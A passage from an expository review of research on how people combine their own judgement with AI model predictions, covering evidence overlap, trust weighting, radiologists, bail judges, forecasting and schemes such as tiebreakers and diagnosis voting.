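- **Impairment:** the person alone is the most accurate, so seeing the model's opinion makes her decisions worse.
- **Automation:** the model alone is the most accurate.

For a person who is right 76% of the time alone and double-counts in this way, their formulas give the following boundaries:

| Overlap | Person alone is best if the model's accuracy is | Joint decision is best if it is | Model alone is best if it is |
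|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | below 87.9% | above 87.9% |
| 50% | never | below 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 90% | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |

When the person and the model share much of their evidence, the joint decision is best only if they are about equally accurate. A weaker model adds little, and the person may count the shared evidence twice. When the model is stronger, she makes its answers worse by giving her own opinion too much weight.

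The person can still have something to add in the automation region. At 50% overlap, the model alone does better than the two together once its accuracy passes 81.6%, but she becomes redundant only at 84.1%, when the model has eight clues, including all four of hers. Between these two figures, she still knows something useful, but double-counting the shared clues lowers accuracy more than her extra knowledge raises it. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse than the model alone. The paper's conclusion that automation eventually becomes the better choice as models improve therefore depends on people continuing to combine opinions badly.

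Under the accuracy formula, impairment is also small for a person who takes the model's odds at face value. She can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with deciding alone, even if she already has all of the model's evidence. She can lose more if she gives the model's odds more than face value.

The exact boundaries depend on the type of decision and the assumptions. For numerical estimates, *A Bayesian Framework* finds the same three regions, but once overlap passes a certain point, the joint decision is no longer the best option at any level of model capability. That point is 75% if the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. In the yes-or-no version, if both answers are equally likely at the start, the joint decision is still best over a narrow range of model capability until overlap reaches 100%. The boundaries are therefore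 a poor guide for a particular hospital, which would also find its overlap hard to measure.

### When lower trust helps

Kong and colleagues represent trust as a number, β, that multiplies the weight a person gives the model's opinion. At β = 1, she gives the model's evidence the full weight that her beliefs about overlap call for, and at β = ½ she gives it half that weight. A calibrated confidence score already reflects how accurate the model is, so they do not treat trust as a belief about accuracy. A person with β below 1 acts as if the score were too extreme.

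If she combines opinions correctly in every other way, β = 1 is best. But if she double-counts the shared evidence, a lower β can offset some of the error. The next table compares full and half trust for a person with τ = 1 who ignores overlap completely, using a weaker model (τ = 0.5) and a stronger one (τ = 1.5).

| | Weaker model, 80% overlap | Stronger model, 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
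| Model alone | 69.1% | 80.7% |
| Joint decision, full trust | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| Joint decision, half trust | 76.3% | 80.2% |

With the weaker model, full trust makes her slightly less accurate than she was alone, because she has already counted four-fifths of its evidence. Half trust reduces the double-counting and makes her slightly more accurate than she was alone. With the stronger model, half trust makes her less accurate than the model, because she gives too little weight to the clues that only the model has.

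For someone who ignores overlap completely, the formula for the best weights implies that the best level of trust is

β = τₕ(1 − λ) / (τₕ − λτₐ).

This is ⅓ for the weaker model in the table and 2 for the stronger one. In general, it is below 1 only when the model is less capable than the person. So when people double-count, lower trust protects them only if the model is less accurate than they are.

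When the model is more accurate than the person, someone who double-counts shared evidence does better by trusting the model more than its confidence warrants. Giving the model double weight would return the joint decision to the optimal 81.4% accuracy, because a yes-or-no answer depends only on the ratio of the model's weight to the person's. Perfectly calibrated trust is therefore not always the best target for someone who misjudges overlap. But the possible improvement in these examples is at most half a percentage point, and neither adjustment gives the person new information.

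### Quiz answers with GPT-4o and Llama

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman released in 2025. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, who answered each question alone and then again after seeing the AI's reply. It leaves out replies in which the AI did not recommend a definite answer.

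| | People alone | Model alone | Joint | Gain over people | Gain over model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 60% | 88.4% | 85.1% | about +25 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | about 62% | 78.7% | 79.5% | about +17 | +0.8 |

*Gains in percentage points. The published averages imply the figures for people alone.*

Both AIs helped people a great deal, but people made GPT-4o's answers significantly worse (p = .002). They corrected 51 of its wrong answers and replaced 89 of its right answers with wrong ones. With Llama, they corrected 74 answers and changed 66 from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

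People seem to have treated the two AIs alike. In cases matched on whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI's answer was right, people ended up with the right answer about equally often with either AI. The AIs' own accuracy accounts for an estimated 93% of the difference in how much they helped people, although the 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 148%.

They also estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.246 to 0.322). Even so, people switched to GPT-4o's answer in 70% of the cases where their first answer differed from it. The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, not to how often people followed the AI, so 0.285 turns a 99.5% chance that the AI is right into about 82%. That is still higher than the 79% accuracy of people who said they were very confident in their own answer.

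The estimate may make people look more unreasonable than they were. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. For about 62% of the paired answers, the AI had been right every time or wrong every time. Participants saw only one reply and could not know this record, so they had good reason to be less certain than someone who had seen every attempt.

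### What better trust would have gained

Kong and colleagues simulated better-calibrated trust to find out how much it could help. Whenever a person's first answer differed from the AI's, a statistical rule chose between them, using the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question to estimate which answer was more likely to be right. The researchers fitted the rule on four-fifths of these disagreements at a time and tested it on the rest.

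With GPT-4o, the rule took the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised joint accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's own 88.4%. So even with information about the AI's record that no participant had, using people's stated confidence to decide when to overrule GPT-4o did not improve on copying its answers.

With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 15 answers out of 1,039. The abstract describes this as a gain of "almost nothing", but the detailed results show a loss. The researchers attribute the result to the rule using only two rough figures, while people could read the AI's reply and judge whether its reasoning made sense. Llama's reasoning was probably wrong often enough for this to be useful. If so, people were using information about the particular answer that a measure of general reliability leaves out. The explanation is plausible, but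 the researchers did not test it, for instance by hiding the reasoning from some participants.

ChatBench offers little evidence about correlation neglect itself. It estimates overlap in two ways. Comparing which questions were difficult for people and for the AIs gives an overlap of 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Working backwards from people's confidence and the weight they gave each AI gives 48% and 37%, which reverses the order. These higher figures cannot be right if we take the clue model literally, because people and GPT-4o would then share more than twice as much evidence as people had in total.

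The researchers prefer the lower figures, which show an overlap of about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and zero in moral reasoning. This fits the idea that people and AIs solve mathematical problems by similar steps. But the measure uses the average person's results on each question, so it is weak evidence of what any individual knew.

Estimates of how well people allowed for overlap vary even more, from about a third of the full correction to all of it. The data are evidence against people ignoring overlap completely. But if overlap was as low as the researchers' preferred estimates, double-counting would have made little difference, and most of the loss with GPT-4o came from people giving it too little weight.

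Both AIs date from 2024, and newer models are much stronger. The crowd workers answering quiz questions also had few private facts to contribute, since the questions contained everything they needed.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

The best weights in the clue model depend on how capable the AI model is and how much evidence it shares with the person. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who does not know how good the AI model is. For example, a scientist might ask a language model to predict the results of many possible experiments. She can easily compare its predictions with her own, but she has to run the experiments to learn which predictions are right.

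Byun and Wilder ask when a person can be sure that using a model will reduce her squared error, whatever the model's true quality within the range she considers possible. They measure the gain over the person working alone, so their results concern what the model adds to the person.

If the adviser knew exactly how the model's predictions relate to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, she may see that its predictions resemble hers but not whether that is because both are close to the truth or because both contain the same mistakes. The less information the model's predictions carry about the truth, the more of the agreement must come from shared mistakes.

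The result depends on three quantities:

- δ is the lowest covariance that the model's predictions might have with the truth. A higher δ means that even in the worst case the model is informative.
- γ is the highest covariance that the model's errors might have with the person's errors.
- e is the share of the variance in the person's predictions that is error.

With her predictions on a suitable scale, she can give the model some positive weight and be certain to improve if and only if

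γ < δ × e.

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the model has no tendency to guess too high when she does. γ is then zero or less, and the model's predictions need only some minimum positive relationship with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the model must be better or her own predictions worse. For example, if δ is 0.6, γ must be below 0.15 when a quarter of the variance in her predictions is error, and below 0.06 when only a tenth is. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, using the model in this cautious way improved on the person's predictions only when those predictions were noisier than the model's.

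Shared evidence always pushes people towards this more difficult situation because it makes the errors in the two opinions positively correlated. In the model of Kong and colleagues, the correlation is λ√(τₐ/τₕ), which is 0.61 in the example with three shared clues. Reducing the overlap can lower it to zero but not below. A negative correlation would need another source, such as a model that tends to err in the opposite direction from people.

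Byun and Wilder study the model's contribution, but the mathematics is the same if we exchange the two parties. Suppose a hospital has checked a model against thousands of outcomes but has no such record for its physicians. The same condition then determines whether the hospital can be sure that giving weight to a physician's opinion will improve on the model. Now e is the share of error in the model's predictions, so as the model gets better, the hospital can be sure of a gain only if the physician's errors have less in common with the model's. She may still have useful information when the condition fails, but the hospital would need outcome data to know how to use it.

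### Do people and GPT-5 make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared human predictions with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version, on two collections of questions. ForecastBench contains questions about future events and trends, for which they had 7,383 human forecasts. The other collection contains questions about the size of the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the social-science experiments. The table of results does not show which of the two AIs these figures describe.

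The ForecastBench result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the AI's. On questions whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, always answering 50% gives an error of at most 0.25, so both were apparently much less accurate than that. Adjusting the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as closely as possible reduced their error to 0.154. Forecasters could be this badly calibrated, but an inconsistency in how the forecasts or outcomes were coded seems at least as likely.

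Even without such a problem, a high correlation between forecasting errors does not prove that people and AIs share evidence. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every yes-or-no question will make identical errors, which gives a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.963 may therefore partly reflect how poor both sets of raw forecasts were.

The social-science figures are easier to believe. The adjusted human predictions had a squared error of 0.00524, and combining them cautiously with the AI's predictions reduced it by about 3%, to 0.00510. The gain was small partly because the AI's own predictions were much worse, with an error of 0.0285.

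Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, such as telling it to correct likely human mistakes or argue against its first answer. Most of these changes had little effect. Asking for contrarian reasoning had the largest effect, lowering the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on the social-science experiments, the only time it became negative. The error of the AI's own social-science predictions rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined predictions fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490.

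## Whether people find and use their extra knowledge

To use clues that differ from the model's, an adviser must notice which cases they bear on, depart from the model in those cases and follow it in the others. Experiments with forecasters and radiologists, and a study of bail judges, suggest that most people do this poorly. The model's advice can also discourage an adviser from looking for information that the model lacks.

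### The same weight for every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's forecasts. The researchers expected people to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights for every product whether or not they had valuable private information about it. They call this naive advice weighting.

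For example, a shop manager might forecast next week's sales of two products. A model that uses past sales and prices predicts 100 units of each. The manager thinks regular customers will buy 80 of each, but a school has told her it will buy 60 more units of the first product, so she forecasts 140 and 80. The shop sells 160 units of the first product and 100 of the second.

| Forecast | First product (sells 160) | Second product (sells 100) | Total error |
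|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 140 | 80 | 40 |
| The model's | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Equal weight on each | 120 | 90 | 50 |
| Hers for the first, the model's for the second | 140 | 100 | 20 |
| The model's plus the school's order | 160 | 100 | 0 |

If she gives the two forecasts equal weight, she relies on the model too much for the first product, because its forecast leaves out the school's order, and too little for the second, where she knows nothing extra. Changing the model's weight equally for both products can't fix this. If that weight is w, her total error is 40 + 20w, so no constant weight between 0 and 1 brings it below 40. Choosing the right forecast for each product reduces the error to 20.

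The approach in the last row works better still. Her own forecast for the first product combines the school's order, which only she knows about, with a guess about regular customers that is worse than the model's. She should add the order to the model's forecast and leave out her guess.

Participants did lean towards a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they knew nothing else about how it worked. Similarly, once the shop manager learns that the model uses only past sales and prices, she can tell that its forecast leaves out the school's order. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get people to stop averaging and instead adjust the algorithm's prediction based only on their private information, as in the last row of the table.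 This reduced error by 34%.

These reductions show that people can learn to use private information better, but they do not measure the gain over the algorithm alone. They are consistent with Hemmer and colleagues' finding that, in estimating house prices, people who knew the model did not have the photographs they had improved on its estimates.

### Radiologists with and without the clinical history

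Online forecasters have little experience of the task. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They read the X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

The history consisted of notes from the doctor who ordered the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI had learned only from X-rays. A history can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a shadow on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely cause, but without one cancer becomes more likely.

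For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether to follow them up. Most saw each patient only once. To compare a radiologist's opinions on the same patient, the researchers had 33 of them assess 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and another 35 assess 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, supplied the correct answers.

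Having the history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, a small but statistically significant improvement. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to their accuracy, whether or not they also had the history. Yet the AI ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did, and seeing its predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's.

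The average combines improvements in some cases with harm in others. The radiologists' judgements improved when the AI confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal decision-maker would do no worse after seeing the AI's predictions, so the radiologists must have combined them wrongly with what they already knew.

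Agarwal and colleagues estimated how, by describing the radiologist's final opinion as

log odds (final) = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds (her opinion without the AI).

Both weights should be 1. In the version that best fitted the data, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologists' own evidence (d) was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little relative weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Kong and colleagues built this error, called correlation neglect, into their model.

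Giving the AI too little weight could not by itself have made anyone worse off, because the radiologist would still have moved her estimate in the right direction, only not far enough. Adding the second error can make her move it in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and that a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30%. If the AI has noticed nothing that she missed, she should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual rate, she can mistake the AI's estimate for new evidence of disease. Giving that evidence full weight would raise her estimate to 62%, and giving it even about a quarter of its weight would raise her estimate to 38%. The data show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although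 correct updating would have lowered them.

Fear of being sued doesn't seem to be the cause. A radiologist worried about missing an abnormality might raise her estimates but never lower them, and these radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause either, because a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers offered to some radiologists at random, made no significant difference.

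The low weight on the AI may have little to do with distrust of machines. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people also reacted too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Similarly, in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), participants reacted less to information another person had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves, even when they saw the other person's information directly.

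So the radiologists did use their private information, but they underused the AI's better reading of the image. A statistical combination of their opinions and the AI's predictions had an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. That gain is modest, and most of the radiologists would have matched the specialists more closely by copying the AI.

The value of the patient history is somewhat uncertain because the specialists who set the reference standard had also read it. Radiologists with the same notes might agree with those specialists more often without being closer to the truth. The main findings held under several other standards, including one based on the other participants' opinions, but every standard in the study depended on radiologists' judgement. The AI also dates from 2019.

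About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research showing that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who will benefit. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. In some American courts, an algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge can override it. She may have good reason to override it if she learns something at the hearing that is not in the algorithm's data.

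It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because courts see how defendants behave before trial only if judges release them. If a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, the mistake goes unseen. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods to handle these missing outcomes and applied them to a US city.

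In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Random overrides do harm when the algorithm is informative. Suppose it recommends release for defendants with a 10% chance of misconduct and detention for those with a 40% chance. A judge who picks one defendant from each group at random and reverses both recommendations detains as many people as before. But she releases someone with a 40% risk instead of someone with a 10% risk, which adds 0.3 expected cases of misconduct. To avoid this increase, she would need to know enough about the two defendants to offset the 30-percentage-point difference.

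Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant private information than the others and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. So useful private information seems to exist in these courtrooms, but most judges who overrode the algorithm either lacked it or gave just as much weight to things that did not matter.

Public pressure can make judges rely more on an algorithm, but it does not seem to help them tell when the algorithm is wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

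Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to what they learn from it about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. The judge might then disregard something she knows about the defendant even though she believes it matters.

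### When advice ends the search

The radiologists received the clinical history without asking for it. In practice, an adviser often has to look for private information by questioning the patient, ordering a test or reading old records. She may see the model's advice before deciding whether to look.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse this situation mathematically. Their decision-maker, who reasons without error, sees the advice, chooses how much more information to gather at a cost to herself, and then acts. The researchers measure decision quality by the value of her final action and leave out the cost of her search, because the people who depend on the decision usually don't bear it.

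They prove that advice cannot lower the average quality of her decisions if there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill and healthy. This holds for any number of possible actions and for a broad class of search costs. With three states, advice can make her decisions worse on average.

Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 are severely ill and gain 3 units from treatment, 300 are at low risk and gain 1 unit, and 600 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3 units. An AI identifies the severely ill perfectly but cannot tell the other two groups apart. The cost of a test depends on how much it reduces the doctor's uncertainty, which the example measures by Shannon entropy. The formulas imply the following numbers:

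| Patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | +3 each | 86 | 100 |
| 300 at low risk | +1 each | 133 | 0 |
| 600 harmed by treatment | −3 each | 9 | 0 |
| **Total value to patients** | | **364** | **300** |

Without the AI, the doctor tests her patients because some of them may be severely ill. The tests are imperfect, but they also find many of the low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. With the AI, she treats the 100 patients it flags. A third of the remaining 900 would gain 1 unit each from treatment, which is too little to justify more tests, so she stops testing and treats none of them, and decision quality falls by about 18%.

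The doctor herself is better off with the AI. Her tests cost the equivalent of 244 units, so the total value net of her costs was 120 without the AI and is 300 with it. If a hospital asked its doctors whether the tool helped them, they would say it did.

The joint decision is now exactly as good as the AI's flag alone. If the doctor had run the same tests as before and used the results for the patients the AI did not flag, she would also have treated the 133 low-risk patients and the 9 whom treatment harms. The total would have been about 407, or 107 more than the AI alone. She did not add this value because she no longer had a reason to run the tests. Showing her the flag only after the tests might not help, since a doctor who expected to see it would still have little reason to run them.

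The general condition concerns G(μ), the decision quality that the doctor reaches from a belief μ once she has done whatever search she finds worthwhile. If advice leads her to belief μ₁ with probability p and to μ₂ otherwise, decision quality changes by

p × G(μ₁) + (1 − p) × G(μ₂) − G(μ).

In the example, the change is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.364 = −0.064 per patient. The change is never negative for any advice if and only if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

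With two states, G is always convex. The doctor's belief is then a single number, the chance of illness, and advice can only raise or lower it. With three states, advice can settle whether a patient is severely ill and so remove the doctor's reason to investigate whether treatment would help or harm patients who are not.

A third state does not always create a problem. Chen and colleagues show that advice cannot lower decision quality when the task is to sort cases into three categories, only correct answers are rewarded, and the effort of searching is measured by Shannon entropy. Advice can lower decision quality when there are four categories of unequal importance, because it may draw the doctor's attention to a likely but unimportant one. The loss in their example is only about 0.6%.

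More informative advice can make decisions worse. If some advice would lower decision quality, then advice can be made steadily more informative, starting from none, in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. Quality falls at first because the doctor stops searching before the advice is good enough to make up for what the search would have found.

This is all theory, and Chen and colleagues present no data on how people search. Real people may stop searching too early even in two-state problems, for instance because they trust the advice too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists spent about 4% longer on a patient when they saw the AI's predictions, so there was no sign that the AI made them hurry. But those radiologists could not order a test or call the patient's doctor, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether advice ends this kind of search.

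### What helps

Ordinary training was not enough to get the radiologists to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly. Before they started, they read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They still gave its evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own.

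Telling people which inputs the model uses has the best support, from experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. This is easy for a model with a dozen inputs. A model that reads a patient's whole record has too many inputs for a physician to easily keep in mind, so the physician would need a shorter description, such as "hospital records up to this morning, but nothing the patient has said today". Whether such a summary would work as well is unknown.

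Another approach is to have an algorithm choose a few facts for the adviser to look at in each case, instead of giving a prediction or recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this approach in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. A hiring manager, for instance, would see a few items from an application and combine them with her own impression of the candidate. She can check these items more easily than a score.

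Readers may draw the wrong conclusion from the choice of facts. If an algorithm tells a house-buyer that the heating is broken, a naive reader judges the rest of the house from that one fact and may conclude that it is all run-down. A sophisticated reader also reasons that the algorithm would have mentioned a leaking roof, so the roof is probably sound. Guo and Spiess prove that a method of choosing facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. It can also be impractical to compute. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

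They tested the idea in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home more than halved the loss compared with always showing the same facts, and even did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Showing more facts can make estimates worse because some facts mislead. A big garden usually goes with a high price, so mentioning a cheap house's big garden would push the reader's estimate the wrong way.

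But an algorithm can leave out misleading facts only if it has a good idea of the right answer. In the basic model, it knows everything that determines how good the decision is, which no real algorithm does. The readers were simulated and had no private information, which Guo and Spiess discuss only as an extension. The closest evidence from people is the house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, in which highlights helped with only one of the two AIs. Those highlights drew attention to what the AI knew and people did not, but an adviser who wants to use her own private information needs to know what the AI has missed.

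A designer can also take people's habits as given and choose when to offer advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) propose designing recommendations around how people actually respond to them, with their decisions when they receive no recommendation as the baseline. They tried this in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and argue that it can explain why some recommendation algorithms did better than others. If a recruiter tends to drop her own sound judgement whenever she sees a recommendation, it may be best to withhold recommendations for the applicants she judges well. This requires data on how she decides with and without recommendations, and most organizations only collect data on decisions made with them.

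## Who combines the two judgements

An adviser who sees the model's advice only selectively must still combine it with what she knows, and most of the radiologists and bail judges did this badly. An organization can instead have a formula or the model combine the two judgements, or use a rule that assigns each case to either the adviser or the model. The choice affects whether a fact that only the adviser knows can influence the decision.

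| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model's output, shown to the person | The person's decision | She gives the advice the wrong weight |
| Independent combination | Two judgements made separately | The result of a formula or vote | It can outvote the one person who knows |
| Person as input | The person's report to the model | The model's decision | Her report mixes knowledge with error |
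| Routing | The recorded details of the case | A decision by the person or the model | The rule cannot use what only she knows |

### The person decides after seeing the advice

Suppose a model is 95% confident that an emergency patient can safely go home, but the patient has told the physician that he has nobody there to look after him. If the physician makes the decision, she can admit him. But she can also overrule the model even when she has no extra information about a patient.

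Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried to keep the benefit and reduce the drawback. Their participants estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A program trained on earlier participants' estimates then showed them an algorithm's estimate only when it seemed likely to be better than their own. Each of the 1,096 participants judged 50 defendants.

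On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw it and 0.781 when the program chose when to show it. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so it did better than people with selective advice. On a second measure, which penalizes large errors less heavily, those people did better, scoring 0.622 against about 0.60 for the algorithm.

People accepted 74% of the advice when the program showed it selectively, compared with 31% when they saw advice every time. Good timing explains little of this difference, because people also accepted 68% of advice that appeared at random. They may take advice more seriously when it is rare.

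The program's only inputs were the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's estimate. If a real judge learned something at the hearing and raised her estimate, the program could wrongly treat the change as an error and show her the algorithm's lower figure. She could ignore that figure, but the participants usually didn't when it was shown to them.

### Two separate judgements and a formula

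If the person and the model judge each case separately, the model's advice cannot influence the person's judgement. A formula then combines the two answers, and sometimes also uses the confidence reported with each.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked when a model gains more from a person than from a second model. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort the same distorted photographs into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. For the least distorted images, the researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the scores of a person and a network, but about 0.7 between those of two people or two networks, so a second network largely repeats the first one's mistakes.

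Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the model's evidence, meaning how far the score for the right answer lies above the others on average, in standard deviations. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the strength of the pair is

√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)).

On a yes-or-no question, accuracy is Φ(strength/√2). Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and take correlations of 0.33 between person and model and 0.71 between two models, which are close to the researchers' estimates across their data. The formula then gives:

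| Added to the model | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| A second model, right 80% of the time | 81.9% |
| A person, right 75% of the time | 82.7% |
| A person, right 70% of the time | 81.1% |
| A person, right 61% of the time | 80.0% |

A person who is right 75% of the time adds more than a second model that is right 80% of the time. She would add as much as the second model if she were right about 73% of the time, and nothing at 61%. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that a person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were fairly similar in accuracy.

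These people saw the same photographs as the networks, so their value came from reading the images differently, not from private information. As Byun and Wilder point out, the theory also assumes that the correlations and strengths are known. An organization would have to estimate them from past cases with known answers.

On the most distorted images, the formula was 63.6% accurate when it combined only the two parties' answers. Adding their confidence ratings and a record of their typical mistakes raised its accuracy to 74.8%.

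Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method that needs no such data. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people from ten earlier datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

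That is a gain over advised people, not over the AI. The published averages imply roughly the following results for every 100 cases:

| | Cases | AI alone right | Advised person right | Tiebreaker method right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right at first | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
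| Total | 100 | 77 | 73 | 77 |

On these figures, the tiebreaker method only matches the AI alone. It does better than advice because people rarely gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right, while a fresh judge often agreed with the AI. But it gave the right answer in only about 6 of the 13 cases where the first person was right and the AI was wrong, compared with 10 when that person kept the final say.

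If everyone's errors were independent, a person who is right with probability p and an AI that is right with probability q would together reach

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the tiebreaker backs the person, and where the tiebreaker backs the AI. With the table's averages of p = 69% and q = 77%, the formula gives about 81%. The actual result was lower, probably in large part because the tiebreakers tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

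Private information makes this worse. The second physician may see only the chart, which doesn't show that the patient has nobody at home, and she would then side with the model. The method also takes more staff time, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best experts as tiebreakers, which would make sense where skill matters more than facts only one person has.

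Voting is harder when the answers are open-ended. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five large language models on 2,133 written cases. They scored each diagnosis by dividing each source's weight by the diagnosis's rank on that source's list, then adding the results. Suppose a physician has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2. The physician lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while the model lists pneumonia first and the clot third. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and ranks above the clot, which scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

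Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding one or more physicians improved the results of each model and of all five together. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. So in roughly 10 to 20 of every 100 cases, a physician supplied a correct diagnosis that the model had missed. Few of these can be lucky guesses, because there are so many possible diagnoses.

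This is a gain over the model alone, though the models date from 2024 or earlier. The physicians and the models read the same case descriptions, so the gain again came from their making different errors rather than from private facts. The formula gave all physicians the same weight on every case, so it would still put pneumonia first even if the physician in the example knew something that made a clot almost certain.

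### The person reports to the model

An adviser can also give her judgement to the model as an input and let the model make the final prediction. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking her to predict the outcome with asking her how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that she has and it does not use.

Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts from past sales that a shop's regular customers will buy 100 units a week. The manager knows about local events, which add or remove 30 units. But to forecast total sales, she also has to guess regular sales, and her guess is 30 units too high or too low at random.

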